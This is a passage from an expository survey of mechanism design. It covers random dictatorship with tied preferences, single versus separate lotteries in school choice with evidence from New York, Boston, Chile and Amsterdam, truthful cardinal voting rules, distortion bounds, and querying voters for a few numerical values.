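| 5 | b and c | 11/30 | 11/30 |

Voter 4 gains and nobody loses, so the original lottery is not ordinally efficient, even though replacing c or d with any other single alternative would make someone worse off.

Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong (2015), in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*, prove that no other extension solves this problem. With at least four voters and four alternatives, no rule can satisfy all of these conditions:

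- It is the same as random dictatorship whenever every voter has a single favourite.
- It treats all voters alike and all alternatives alike.
- It always chooses an ordinally efficient lottery.
- It is truthful, even in the weak sense that no voter can get a lottery with higher expected utility under every utility function that fits her ranking.

The proof compares 13 preference profiles. In the first, symmetry requires a and b to have equal probability, and likewise c and d. Efficiency rules out giving any probability to c and d, because moving it to a and b would help two voters and hurt nobody. The rule must therefore choose a and b with probability 1/2 each. Brandl and colleagues then use truthfulness and efficiency to work out what the rule must do in the other profiles, many of which differ from an earlier one in a single ballot.

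In the final profile, every voter has a single favourite. Random dictatorship elects b with probability 1/2, and a and c with probability 1/4 each. Voter 4 ranks the alternatives b, c, a, d. The earlier steps imply that if she claimed to like b and c equally, the rule would elect each of them with probability 1/2. This would shift a 1/4 chance from a to c, which she prefers, so the rule is not truthful.

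This conflict does not arise when rankings are strict. Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that random dictatorship is the only truthful rule that treats voters alike and never elects an alternative when everyone prefers another one. Random dictatorship is also ordinally efficient.

The theorem does not rule out efficient and truthful rules other than random dictatorship. If every voter values some alternatives at 1 and the rest at 0, electing the alternative with the most approvals maximises welfare. Nobody can gain by misreporting, because approving a worthless alternative can only help it win, and withholding approval from a valued one can only hurt its chances. In the five-voter example, this rule elects a. Unlike random dictatorship, however, it does not protect minorities. If 51 of 100 voters approve only of a and the other 49 approve only of b, then b has no chance of winning.

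## Lotteries that break ties in school priorities

School districts use lotteries to order applicants who have equal priority. Deferred acceptance then treats the lottery order as if it were a real priority, which can rule out trades that would harm nobody.

### How an arbitrary order leaves useful trades unmade

Deferred acceptance works in rounds. Students apply to their first choices, and each school provisionally holds its highest-priority applicants and rejects the rest. Rejected students apply to their next choices, and each school compares them with the students it already holds. The procedure ends when no student has another application to make. Students cannot gain by misreporting their preferences, and the result is stable, meaning that if a student prefers another school to her own, that school is full and everyone there has at least as high a priority as she does.

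Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara apply to schools a, b and c, which have one seat each and no priorities. Ann ranks them b, a, c, while Ben and Cara rank them a, b, c. Each school holds its own lottery. School a draws the order Ann, Cara, Ben, and school b draws Ben, Ann, Cara.

| Round | Applications | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann to b, Ben and Cara to a | a rejects Ben |
| 2 | Ben to b | b rejects Ann |
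| 3 | Ann to a | a rejects Cara |
| 4 | Cara to b | b rejects Cara |
| 5 | Cara to c | c admits Cara |

Ann ends up at a and Ben at b, so each has the other's first choice. They could swap without affecting Cara. Cara has a better lottery number than Ben at school a, but that number is arbitrary. With these preferences and separate lotteries, two students want to swap one time in six.

Using the same lottery at every school prevents this when there are no priorities. No school rejects the student with the best number, the next student can lose a seat only to her, and so on. The result is the same as under random serial dictatorship, which is Pareto efficient when preferences are strict.

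A single lottery can still fail if some schools have real priorities. Suppose b gives priority to Ben, then Ann, then Cara, and c gives priority to Cara, then Ann, then Ben. The lottery then matters only at a, and if its order is Ann, Cara, Ben, the rounds go as in the table. This example comes from *Strategy-proofness versus Efficiency in Matching with Indifferences* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth, 2009). The paper also proves that if separate lotteries can produce an assignment that no single lottery can, some other stable assignment is better for at least one student and worse for none.

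### Stable improvement cycles

Erdil and Ergin (2008), in *What's the Matter with Tie-breaking?*, showed how to find the missing trades after the draw. Their procedure starts from any stable assignment and repeats three steps:

1. For each school, list the students who would prefer it to their current school, and keep only those with the highest real priority.
2. Look for a cycle in which each student is on the list for the next student's school.
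3. Move each student in the cycle to the next student's school.

In the example with priorities, Ann has a seat at school a and Ben has one at school b. Ben and Cara both want a and are tied there, so both are on its list. Ann and Cara both want b, but only Ann is on its list because she has higher priority there. Ann and Ben therefore form a cycle and swap seats. The assignment remains stable because nobody else who wants either seat has a higher priority for it. Erdil and Ergin prove that such a cycle exists whenever another stable assignment would help some students and hurt none.

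A student can sometimes gain by misreporting her ranking under this procedure. Suppose Ann's real ranking is b, c, a. If she reports it, she loses b to Ben and gets c, while Cara keeps a. Ben doesn't want c, so Ann can't trade it for b. But if she reports b, a, c, she gets a, her least favourite school, and can swap it for b because Ben wants it.

No other procedure avoids this problem. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues prove that, for any given tie-break, no truthful mechanism is at least as good as deferred acceptance for every student and sometimes better. Suppose such a mechanism existed and gave Dora school x when deferred acceptance would give her something worse. Now suppose she lists only x.

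- Deferred acceptance gives her nothing. Otherwise she could have got x by shortening her original list, and deferred acceptance would not be truthful.
- The supposedly better mechanism also gives her nothing. Deferred acceptance never leaves a seat empty if a student wants it more than her own assignment, so an improvement can rearrange the students who have seats but cannot add anyone.
- If x really is the only school Dora wants, she can therefore gain by submitting her original list, which gets her x. The mechanism is not truthful after all.

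### Why a single lottery produces more first choices

Suppose 200 students all rank both schools x and y, which have 80 seats each and no priorities. Half rank x first, and the other half rank y first.

With a single lottery, about 160 students get their first choice and 40 get no place. A number too low for one school is also too low for the other. With separate lotteries, a student who fails at x gets a new number at y, where she may displace someone who ranked y first. That student then applies to x, also with a new number. The process settles when each school has had about 145 applicants and admitted 55 per cent of them. About 111 students then get their first choice, 49 get their second and 40 still get no place.

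Separate lotteries thus turn 49 first choices into second choices without seating any more students. They also leave beneficial trades unmade, of the same kind that make random serial dictatorship ordinally inefficient. Before the draw, each student has about a 25 per cent chance of her second choice, and students with opposite preferences would all like to exchange these chances. More generally, in models with very many students and no priorities, a single lottery allocates the popular schools ex ante efficiently and separate lotteries do not, according to *Allocating Students to Schools* (Che, Grenet and He, 2025).

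### Scarce seats and spare seats

The example has too few seats for everyone, and *What matters in school choice tie-breaking?* (Ashlagi and Nikzad, 2020) shows that the comparison depends on this shortage. In the paper's model, all students prefer every popular school to every non-popular one, and their rankings within each group are random. The popular schools have too few seats for all students, but there are enough seats overall.

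Among students who get into popular schools, a single lottery is better than separate lotteries at each school in almost every respect. More of them get their first choice, more get one of their top two, and so on. Their outcomes are also more equal, although people usually defend separate lotteries as fairer. When seats are scarce, a displaced student rarely finds an empty one, so she usually displaces someone else. Separate lotteries make these chains of rejections much longer because a student gets a new number each time she applies to another school.

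At the less popular schools, the choice between a single lottery and separate lotteries involves a trade-off. Spare seats end rejection chains quickly, and the average student gets about equally far down her list under both rules. But a single lottery concentrates rejections on students with bad lottery numbers, so more students get a top choice and more end up far down their lists than under separate lotteries, which spread rejections more evenly. Ashlagi and Nikzad therefore suggest a hybrid, with one shared lottery for all the popular schools and separate lotteries for the others.

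They tested the idea on New York applications from 2007–08, counting a school as popular if enough students ranked it first to fill its seats. For students assigned to these schools, a single lottery again gave better results at every rank. The test matters because New York's schools, unlike those in the model, have many seats, real priorities and no clear division into two tiers.

### Short lists and long lists

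A second lottery number does not help students who list only one school. Suppose half of the 200 students list only their first choice. A single lottery still gives 80 per cent of each group a seat. With separate lotteries, each school admits about 69 per cent of its applicants, so students who list one school have a 69 per cent chance of a seat, while those who list two have a 91 per cent chance.

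Nick Arnosti proved a general version of this in 2023, for large markets in which only the lottery determines priority. *Rules, Choice, and Chance* (Mukhopadhyay, Strasser Ceballos and colleagues, 2026) describes his results. Compared with separate lotteries, a single lottery makes students with short lists more likely to get a seat and students with long lists less likely. A single lottery also gives students a higher chance of getting one of their top *k* choices for *k* up to some rank, after which separate lotteries do at least as well.

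The number of students left without a seat depends on how many applications students make in total, since each further application may reach a school with space. Separate lotteries at each school often lead to more applications and so fill more seats, but Arnosti found that a single lottery fills more for some distributions of list length.

A district could also use lottery numbers that are related but not identical. *Correlation of rankings in matching markets* (Castera, Loiseau and Pradelski, 2022) covers these intermediate cases and allows for several priority groups. As students' numbers at different schools become more alike, the number needed for admission falls and more students get their first choice. In the example where everyone lists both schools, the cutoff moves from the top 55 per cent to the top 80 per cent as the numbers go from independent to identical. But students whose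 own numbers become more alike are more likely to end up without a place, because a bad draw at one school makes a bad draw at the other more likely. A student is best off with independent numbers while everyone else has a single number for all schools.

### Evidence from New York and Boston

When New York redesigned its system in 2003, officials thought it fairer to give each student a different lottery number at each programme. They changed their minds after seeing simulations based on the lists students had submitted. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues later repeated the simulations with about 78,700 eighth-grade applicants from 2006–07, averaging over 250 random draws for each rule. The last column shows the results of applying stable improvement cycles to the single-lottery outcomes.

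| Assignment | Separate lotteries | Single lottery | Single lottery plus cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | 29,850 | 32,105 | 32,702 |
| Second or third | 24,422 | 23,575 | 23,591 |
| Fourth to seventh | 15,869 | 14,463 | 14,057 |
| Eighth to twelfth | 3,160 | 2,971 | 2,765 |
| None | 5,427 | 5,613 | 5,613 |

The single lottery gives about 2,255 more students their first choice than separate lotteries at each school do, but it leaves about 187 more without an assignment. It also places more students in one of their top two choices, top three, and so on up to the top seven, where the difference is small.

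All 250 single-lottery draws left room for improvement. On average, cycles would give about 1,490 students, or 1.9 per cent, a school they prefer. Ignoring priorities as well would help another 4,300, but nearly 35,000 students would then prefer a school that had admitted someone with lower priority to their own. These figures depend on the submitted lists being true preferences. That is a reasonable assumption under deferred acceptance, but the lists might change if the city introduced cycles and gave students a reason to misreport.

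In Boston, among roughly 2,900 applicants to the first year of elementary school, the single lottery gave 95 more students their first choice than separate lotteries did, and cycles would have helped only six or seven more. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues suspect that Boston's geography and the younger age of the children produce a different pattern of preferences. They leave open which patterns make the loss large.

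### Amsterdam and the laboratory

Amsterdam's school draw of 3 June 2015 used a separate lottery for each school (Gautier, de Haan and colleagues, 2015, *Simulatie analyse matching en plaatsing voortgezet onderwijs Amsterdam 2015*). Two families who wanted to exchange seats went to court, and the city then switched to a single lottery for all schools. Ashlagi and Nikzad looked in the New York data for pairs of students who would want to exchange seats. Under separate lotteries they found many such pairs at popular schools and few elsewhere, and under a single lottery they found none.

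The Amsterdam researchers also surveyed students about their preferences, so they could do more than count ranks. An early report, *Schoolkeuze Voorgezet Onderwijs in Amsterdam Verslag van een Simulatiestudie* (2014), based its simulations only on students recommended for the pre-university track, because 65 per cent of them had answered and the response rate among other students was much lower. According to Ashlagi and Nikzad, a 2015 study by the same group found the same pattern as in New York, with more students getting their top choices under a single lottery, but fewer getting low choices or going unassigned under separate ones. In *The Performance of School Assignment Mechanisms in Practice*, De Haan, Gautier and colleagues (2023) estimated utilities from register and survey data and found that deferred acceptance produces higher average welfare than the city's version of the Boston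 mechanism.

*Tie-Breaking and Efficiency in the Laboratory School Choice* (Cho, Hafalir and Lim, 2022) reports an experiment that tested whether misreporting would cancel the gains from improvement cycles. Participants saw a map of an island with three districts, each with one student and one school. Each school gave priority to the local student and tied the other two. In the baseline version, more than 45 per cent of deferred acceptance outcomes were inefficient. That figure is weak evidence of how common inefficiency is in real cities, because the researchers needed preferences that would produce it.

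Some participants misreported their preferences under improvement cycles, but the procedure still recovered most of the loss because it carries out any beneficial trade in the reported lists. Another mechanism, which let each student name one school to favour them in ties, achieved almost no gain in the baseline. Students had to coordinate on which schools to name, and even groups of three rarely managed to.

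### Luck in New York and Chile

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used simulations to study how much a student's lottery number matters. New York releases only aggregate data, so they generated lists for 70,807 applicants from the 2024–25 admissions round. They gave each district a typical ranking of programmes, let students' lists vary randomly around it, and adjusted the variation until the results resembled the published figures. New York uses a single lottery, and the differences between the luckiest and unluckiest tenths of students were very large:

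| | Luckiest tenth | Unluckiest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 71.8% | 13.3% |
| One of top five choices | 97.3% | 45.7% |
| Unmatched | 1.5% | 44.1% |

The direction of these differences follows from stability. If two students have the same list and the same priorities, the one with the better number can never do worse, because she would have higher priority for any seat the other got. The sizes of the differences are less certain. The simulated share of students with a top-three choice differed from the real share by 5.6 percentage points in the average district. Applicants that year could also see their lottery numbers, but the model does not let those with bad numbers respond by listing more programmes, so it may overstate how many of them end up without a seat.

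Longer lists would help unlucky students get a seat, but would place some other students in programmes they like less. In the simulations, when everyone had to list at least 15 programmes, about 4,450 more students were matched, but about 4,300 fewer got one of their top three choices. Among the unluckiest tenth, students who were already matched with shorter lists fell from about their third choice to about their sixth, on average. This assumes that families would fill the extra places on their lists with programmes they really prefer to the ones further down.

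For Chile, which uses separate lotteries, the researchers had the actual lists of 124,492 high school applicants. They ran both rules on these lists:

| | Separate lotteries | Single lottery |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 53.9% | 56.1% |
| One of top two | 70.6% | 71.5% |
| One of top three | 78.8% | 79.1% |
| One of top five | 85.7% | 85.5% |
| Unmatched | 11.7% | 12.0% |

A single lottery would give about 2,700 more students their first choice and leave a few hundred more unmatched. The order reverses at the fourth choice, earlier than in New York. The gain in first choices varies by region, from about six percentage points in Antofagasta to almost nothing in the far south.

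Chile's current rule, which uses separate lotteries, reduces the role of luck more in whether a student gets any of her top five choices, or any seat at all, than in whether she gets her first choice. When students are sorted by their lottery number at their first choice, the share who get that choice falls almost as steeply from the luckiest tenth to the unluckiest as it would with a single lottery. Sorting them by their best number at any of their top five schools makes luck seem to matter less, because the fall is then 16 percentage points, compared with 58.5 in New York.

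### Why rank counts cannot settle the question

In both New York and Chile, a single lottery produces more first choices and more unmatched students. Whether total welfare rises depends on how much students value each outcome. Suppose, for simplicity, that every student values her first choice at v, any other school on her list at w, and no seat at zero. For every 100 students in Chile, a single lottery adds 2.18 first choices and 0.39 unmatched students, so it changes welfare by

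2.18 × (v − w) − 0.39 × w.

This is positive only if v exceeds w by more than 18 per cent. With the New York figures for 2006–07, the threshold is about 8 per cent. A single lottery therefore produces more welfare if students care a lot about getting their first choice, and less if they mainly want a seat at any school on their list. The value of having no seat also depends on students' other options, since New York places unmatched students in a later round and some families can pay for a private school.

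The gap between lucky and unlucky students also does not show which rule gives the higher sum of expected utilities. Under either rule, students with the same list and priorities have the same chances as each other before the draw. A district may reasonably want to limit inequality after the draw, but that is a different goal from maximising this sum.

Two assignments can give the same number of people their first, second and third choices and still differ in total welfare. In the earlier example of three people who all rank a, b, c, every assignment gives one person a first choice, one a second and one a third. But total welfare is 1.8 if b goes to the person who likes it almost as much as a, and 1.2 otherwise. If a, b and c are schools without priorities, that person gets b only a third of the time under either lottery rule.

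## Whether asking for numbers helps when people can misreport

If those three people reported honest numerical values, a planner could see who likes b almost as much as a and give that person b. But people who know how a mechanism uses their numbers may misreport them to get an outcome they prefer. The election below comes from *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting* (Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen, 2013). Values are unit-range, and range voting elects the alternative with the highest total.

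| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Voter 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2.3 | 2 | 1 |

If everyone reports honestly, a wins, although voter 1 prefers b. If she instead reports a value of 0 for a, its total falls to 1.6 and b wins. She gains 0.3, but social welfare falls from 2.3 to 2. Voter 3 cannot reverse this, because even reporting 1 for a would raise its total only to 1.8. Plurality would also have elected b, so asking for numbers does not improve the outcome in this case.

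### What a truthful rule can still learn

A truthful rule without a lottery must ignore intensities. Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues (2016) give the reason in a footnote to *Continuity and Incentive Compatibility in Cardinal Voting Mechanisms*. Suppose a voter could change the winner by changing her numbers while keeping the same ranking. She prefers one of the two winners, so she would always report the numbers that produce it, even when they were false. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem of the 1970s shows that if at least three alternatives can win, the only truthful rules without a lottery are dictatorships.

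Lotteries leave more room. A rule could draw a voter and let her choose between b for certain and a coin toss between a and c. Her honest answer depends on how much she likes b, and she has no reason to give any other. Feige and Tennenholtz (2011), in *Responsive Lotteries*, designed lotteries under which a voter's true utilities, up to a change of scale, are her only best report. One of these, the quadratic lottery, handles three alternatives. If the voter reports a value of α for her second choice, the lottery elects

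- her first choice with probability (4 − α²)/6,
- her second choice with probability (1 + 2α)/6,
- her last choice with probability (1 − α)²/6.

A higher α raises the chance of the second choice and lowers the chances of the other two. If her true value is t, her expected utility is (4 − α² + t + 2tα)/6, which is highest when α equals t. For voter 1 in the table, an honest report of 0.7 gives an expected utility of 0.865, and claiming that a is worthless would reduce this to 0.783.

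### The theorems of Gibbard and Hylland

*Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) describes every truthful lottery that uses strict rankings, assuming that voters may submit any ranking and have any utilities consistent with it. Each is a lottery over unilateral rules, where the outcome depends only on one fixed voter's ballot, and duple rules, which can elect only one of two fixed alternatives. Random dictatorship is a lottery over unilateral rules. Drawing two alternatives at random and holding a majority vote between them is a lottery over duple rules, and its distortion under unit-range is of order m², which is worse than ignoring the ballots.

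Gibbard called his examples unattractive, and requiring efficiency narrows the choice further. A truthful rule that never elects an alternative when everyone prefers another must be a lottery over dictatorships. If the rule must also be ex ante efficient for every utility profile, one fixed voter must decide every outcome. This is because two voters with opposite favourites may both prefer a compromise to a coin toss, and random dictatorship never elects one.

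The theorem does not extend to ballots with ties. For example, serial dictatorship with a fixed order of voters is truthful, but no mixture of unilateral and duple rules reproduces it. Gibbard thought this made little difference, since any truthful rule must still behave like one of his mixtures whenever nobody reports a tie.

Aanund Hylland showed in 1980 that asking for numerical values does not help if the rule must also be efficient, meaning that it never elects an alternative when everyone prefers another. If there are at least three alternatives and nobody values two of them equally, every truthful and efficient rule is a lottery over dictatorships with fixed odds, even when voters submit numerical values. The quadratic lottery avoids this result because it can elect an alternative that every voter ranks last, and the small chance of that outcome is part of what deters voters from exaggerating.

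Hylland's efficiency condition greatly reduces welfare in the worst case, since random dictatorship's ratio can reach m − 1, as in the earlier example with a shared second choice. Truthful rules that sometimes elect a unanimously disliked alternative can have a much lower ratio when m is large.

### Truthful rules with many alternatives

Under unit-range, the best ordinal lottery has a distortion of order √m if voters are honest. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen prove that truthful ordinal rules cannot do better than order m^(2/3). Their proof uses an election like the following one, with 1,001 alternatives, one of which is z:

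- Each of 1,000 voters values only her favourite, a different one for each voter, and ranks z last.
- Each of another 100 voters values eleven alternatives at about 1. Ten of these are valued by nobody else in this group, and the eleventh is z.

Alternative z has a welfare of about 100, and every other alternative has a welfare of about 2, so a good rule would elect z fairly often. But by Gibbard's theorem, a truthful ordinal rule can only randomize over rules that each use a single ballot or choose between two fixed alternatives. We can also assume that the rule treats all voters alike and all alternatives alike, since randomly shuffling the names of voters and alternatives never makes its distortion worse.

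If the rule consults one ballot, it can give the alternative in eleventh place at most a 1/11 chance of winning. If it gave more, some higher place would have a smaller chance, and the voter would gain by swapping the alternatives in those two places. The chance that the ballot comes from one of the 100 voters who value z is only 1/11, so z wins less than 1 per cent of the time. If the rule draws two alternatives instead, the pair includes z only 0.2 per cent of the time. Expected welfare is therefore below 3, and the ratio is at least 33. The same limit applies to cardinal rules that consult a single random ballot.

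Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen's rule had a distortion of order m^(3/4). Lee (2013), in *Maximization of Relative Social Welfare on Truthful Cardinal Voting Schemes*, reduced this to order m^(2/3), matching the lower bound. Lee's rule picks a voter at random, then elects either her favourite or a random one of her top m^(1/3) alternatives, with equal probability. It also works when voters value some alternatives equally, breaking ties by a fixed order of the alternatives.

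Lee's conclusion that no truthful rule can do better is too strong. It assumes that every truthful rule is ordinal, but the quadratic lottery is truthful and not ordinal. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen left open whether a cardinal rule that combines several ballots could have a distortion of lower order.

The difference between √m and m^(2/3) is also hard to see in elections of ordinary size. With 1,001 alternatives, the example shows that truthful ordinal rules have a distortion of at least 33, but the best general guarantee given earlier for rules that need not be truthful is about 63. It would take tens of thousands of alternatives for these bounds to show that requiring truthfulness increases distortion.

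### Three alternatives

Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen showed that numbers help when there are three alternatives and many voters. The figures below are their bounds, converted to distortion. For comparison, random dictatorship has a distortion of 2 and a uniform draw has 3.

| Truthful rules allowed | Lowest possible distortion |
|---|---|
| Ordinal, using one random ballot | about 1.64 |
| Any ordinal rule | 1.56 to 1.63 |
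| Cardinal, using one random ballot | 1.33 to 1.52 |
| Any cardinal rule | 1.06 to 1.52 |

The quadratic lottery alone has a distortion of about 1.618. In its worst case, roughly three quarters of the voters care only about a, and the rest split evenly between b and c. The lottery gives a third of each ballot's probability to alternatives that the voter considers worthless. Using random dictatorship 29 per cent of the time reduces this waste and lowers the distortion to 1.52. No truthful ordinal rule can have a distortion below 1.56, so the proven advantage of numbers is only about 3 per cent, although the bounds allow a larger one.

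The figure of 1.06 comes from the three-voter election at the start of this section. Suppose a truthful rule always achieved at least 94 per cent of the best possible welfare. With honest reports, it would have to elect *a* at least 54 per cent of the time, which leaves voter 1 with at most 0.838. If she claimed that *a* was worthless, *b* would look best, and the rule would have to elect *b* so often that she got at least 0.88. She would gain by lying, so no truthful rule can guarantee 94 per cent. If voters may value alternatives equally, the distortion of every truthful rule also grows without limit as alternatives are added, but the proven growth is very slow and requires vastly more alternatives than voters.

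### Zhou's theorem for assignment

Lin Zhou proved in 1990 that, with three or more people, no assignment mechanism can be truthful, ex ante efficient and symmetric, even if it uses numerical values. Symmetric means that people who report the same utilities get the same expected utility. Any two of these conditions are compatible. A fixed picking order is truthful and efficient but not symmetric, random serial dictatorship is truthful and symmetric but not ex ante efficient, and the Hylland–Zeckhauser pseudo-market is efficient and symmetric but not truthful.

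Even without symmetry, the planner has little choice. Heo and colleagues characterise the ordinal mechanisms that are truthful and unambiguously efficient, under some further regularity conditions. These mechanisms serve people one or two at a time. When they serve two, a possibly biased coin decides who picks first.

### Letting people misreport

A planner could instead let people exaggerate and hope for a good equilibrium. *Social Welfare in One-Sided Matching Mechanisms* shows that under unit-sum utilities, this improves the worst case by at most a constant factor. Any mechanism that has equilibria has, for some utilities, an equilibrium whose welfare is below the optimum by a factor of order √n.

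To see why, take 100 people in ten groups of ten, where each group has its own favourite item. Everyone values their group's favourite at very slightly more than 0.01 and all the other items equally. In any equilibrium, someone in each group has at most a 1/10 chance of getting the group's favourite. Pick one such person from each group, and suppose these ten people instead value their favourite at 1 and everything else at 0. Each still wants the highest possible chance of getting that favourite, so the same reports are still an equilibrium. As in the earlier example with ten groups, expected welfare is then at most about 1.9, while the best assignment would give at least 10.

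This argument depends heavily on the unit-sum convention. In the example, someone who barely prefers one item and someone who cares only about that item have the same preferences over lotteries, so no mechanism could induce them to behave differently. Unit-range would give them identical values, and the example would disappear. For unit-range there is only a weaker result, a loss of order n^(1/4), which applies when people may still have a small incentive to change their reports.

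Both standard ordinal mechanisms keep the loss to order √n at every equilibrium. This is less obvious for probabilistic serial, because people can manipulate it. The jth item to run out lasts at least until time j/n, because n people need that long to acquire j whole items. If someone moves an item to the top of her list, it still lasts at least a quarter as long as before. She can therefore secure a reasonable share of the item she would get in the best assignment by ranking it first, and in equilibrium she does at least that well.

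Even in the best equilibrium, the loss remains if the mechanism is fair in the modest sense that everyone can secure at least the expected utility of an equal lottery. Suppose that, among 100 people, ten each value a different one of ten popular items at 1 and nothing else, while the other 90 value each popular item at 0.1. Each of the 90 must then have at least a 10 per cent chance of a popular item. Together they take at least nine of the ten on average, so expected total welfare is at most 1.9 instead of 10. Misreporting does not cause this loss, because a planner who knew everyone's values would lose just as much by giving the same guarantee.

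Deterministic mechanisms do much worse. Maximising the total of the reported values has a worst-case equilibrium loss of order n², and so does having people pick in a fixed sequence, which ignores the numbers.

### Attempts to derive ordinality

*Ordinality in Random Allocation* (2025) observes that researchers often impose ordinality on lotteries with little discussion of why. If other reasonable requirements already implied ordinality, using only rankings would sacrifice nothing further. Several papers have proved such implications, but some assume much more than others.

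Pycia and Ünver (2025) prove in *Ordinal Simplicity in Discrete Mechanism Design* that every group strategy-proof mechanism is ordinal. A mechanism is group strategy-proof if no group can misreport in a way that helps one of its members and hurts none. Their earlier paper, *Arrovian Efficiency and Auditability in Discrete Mechanism Design* (2021), shows that a mechanism is group strategy-proof exactly when no individual can gain by misreporting and the mechanism is non-bossy, meaning that nobody can change what others get without changing what she gets herself.

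Without non-bossiness, a truthful mechanism can still use numerical reports. Suppose Ann always picks first, and Ben picks second if Ann reports a strong preference for her favourite item. Otherwise Cara picks second. Ann gets her favourite either way, so the mechanism is truthful even though it uses her numbers. But Ben and Ann can collude without making Ann worse off, which is a good reason to object to the mechanism, so group strategy-proofness is a plausible requirement here.

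However, the result does not carry over to lotteries. If a single voter chooses between b for certain and a coin toss between a and c, no group can gain by lying, yet the outcome depends on the intensity of the voter's preferences. Pycia and Ünver also show that any mechanism that maximises an Arrovian social welfare function is ordinal. Such a function must satisfy Arrow's independence condition, which already prevents a rule from using intensities.

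Ehlers and colleagues allow lotteries, and replace non-bossiness with continuity when they study voting. They prove that a truthful rule is ordinal if its lottery varies uniformly continuously with a voter's utilities when her ranking is held fixed. The utility functions (1, 0.9, 0) and (1, 0.1, 0) illustrate the main idea. Dividing all the values by 1,000 leaves the voter's preferences unchanged and, under their conditions, leaves the lottery unchanged too. The two scaled functions are almost identical, so uniform continuity requires almost identical lotteries. Dividing by ever larger numbers brings the functions arbitrarily close together, so the two lotteries must be the same.

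The weak point is that the two "almost identical" voters disagree about many lotteries, and shrinking the numbers does not bring their preferences closer together. Carroll (2018), in *On mechanisms eliciting ordinal preferences*, also calls this continuity condition strong and notes that if it applied across different rankings too, the rule would have to ignore the voter completely. With ordinary continuity, Ehlers and colleagues show only that rescaling a voter's utilities makes no difference. The quadratic lottery satisfies ordinary continuity and still uses intensities.

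For assignment, the result of Ehlers and colleagues also requires non-bossiness. Heo and colleagues cite a result for three people that requires only a much weaker form of continuity, but it also requires efficiency and equal treatment of the items.

Carroll considers people who are unsure of their preferences over lotteries, and whose uncertainty others' information could help to resolve. If a planner's goal depends only on rankings, and some mechanism achieves it however this uncertainty is resolved, an ordinal mechanism can achieve it too. The basic version of the argument assumes that nobody is indifferent between outcomes, which excludes assignment, but Carroll extends it by allowing preferences that do not follow expected utility. The argument is a sensible defence of rankings for goals such as ordinal efficiency. It does not apply to maximising social welfare, for which Carroll says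 a planner should ask for cardinal information.

### Mechanisms that are almost truthful

The pseudo-market is the main cardinal mechanism that becomes nearly truthful in large markets. With thousands of applicants and many copies of each item, one person's report hardly affects the prices, so she can gain almost nothing by lying. Eduardo Azevedo and Eric Budish call this kind of property strategy-proofness in the large. The pseudo-market suits school places better than unique items such as university rooms, whose prices can change with a single report.

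Even with honest reports, the pseudo-market recovers only part of the loss. It finds exchanges that benefit everyone, but it cannot give more to someone just because she has more at stake.

Having many participants helps much less in range voting. A single voter rarely changes the result of a large election, so she can expect to gain very little by exaggerating, and in that sense the rule is almost truthful. But she can also expect to lose just as little. Her report matters only when the election is close, and exaggerating can still benefit her then. The large-election results of Nuñez and Laslier, discussed earlier, therefore predict overstatement rather than honesty.

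Strategic reports can also show how strongly people prefer one option to another. Under the Boston mechanism, each school first admits applicants who ranked it first, and considers others only if seats remain. Suppose the three people from the earlier example, who all prefer a to b to c, apply under this mechanism. If the one who likes b almost as much as a ranks b first and the others rank a first, she gets b for certain, and a coin toss decides which of the others gets a and which gets c. Nobody can gain by changing their ranking, and total welfare is 1.8, compared with an average of 1.4 under deferred acceptance with a single or separate lottery. This result depends on people guessing correctly how others will rank the schools. Deferred acceptance did better in the Amsterdam estimates mentioned earlier.

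## Recovering part of the missing information

The results in this section all assume that people answer honestly. A planner can then avoid much of the welfare loss by asking people for a few numerical values in addition to their rankings. A few are enough because each one also sets a minimum value for every option ranked above it and a maximum for every option ranked below it.

### Binary search in elections

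Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2019), in *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain*, studied rules that receive full rankings and may then query each voter's value for a few alternatives. The simplest rule queries each voter's values for her top λ alternatives, counts the rest as zero and elects the alternative with the highest total. With m alternatives, its distortion is at most 1 + (m − 1)/λ, even if utilities are not normalised. With one query per voter, this bound is m.

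Their main rule chooses its questions by binary search. With 1,024 alternatives, the basic version works as follows:

1. Ask each voter for her value for her favourite. Suppose she says 96.
2. Find the last alternative in her ranking that is worth at least 1/32 of this, which is 3. The rule asks about the alternative halfway down her list, then halfway through whichever half contains the cut-off, and so on. Ten questions are enough.
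3. Count her favourite at 96, every other alternative down to the cut-off at 3, and the rest at 0.
4. Elect the alternative with the highest total.

The distortion is at most 64, because the best alternative's welfare has two parts, each at most 32 times the winner's total. The first part comes from values above the cut-off, which are at most 32 times what the rule counts. The second part comes from values below the cut-off, each less than 1/32 of that voter's top value. This part is therefore less than T/32, where T is the sum of everyone's top values. The rule counts all of T, spread over 1,024 alternatives, so the winner's total is at least T/1,024, and T/32 is at most 32 times that total.

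More cut-offs give a finer picture. With k of them, each lower than the last by a factor of m^(1/(k+1)), the same argument gives a distortion of at most 2m^(1/(k+1)) from about k × log₂ m questions. The distortion stays below a constant if the number of questions grows as the square of log m. For 1,024 alternatives, the two methods compare as follows:

| Questions per voter | Distortion when asking about top alternatives | Distortion with binary search |
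|---|---|---|
| 11 (one cut-off) | 94 | 64 |
| 41 (four cut-offs) | 26 | 8 |
| 91 (nine cut-offs) | 12 | 4 |

With only 100 alternatives, asking about the top of the list gives a better guarantee than binary search for the same number of questions. Binary search is therefore an improvement for very long lists, which few people could rank.

The answers can be approximate, because errors of up to a constant factor increase the bounds by only a constant factor. Most of the questions can also be comparisons, such as whether b is worth at least 1/32 as much as the voter's favourite. This is like asking whether she would prefer b for certain to a 1/32 chance of her favourite and a worthless outcome otherwise. Under unit-sum utilities, comparisons alone are enough for constant distortion, because knowing roughly what share of the top value each alternative is worth also determines the top value.

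### Two questions per person in assignment

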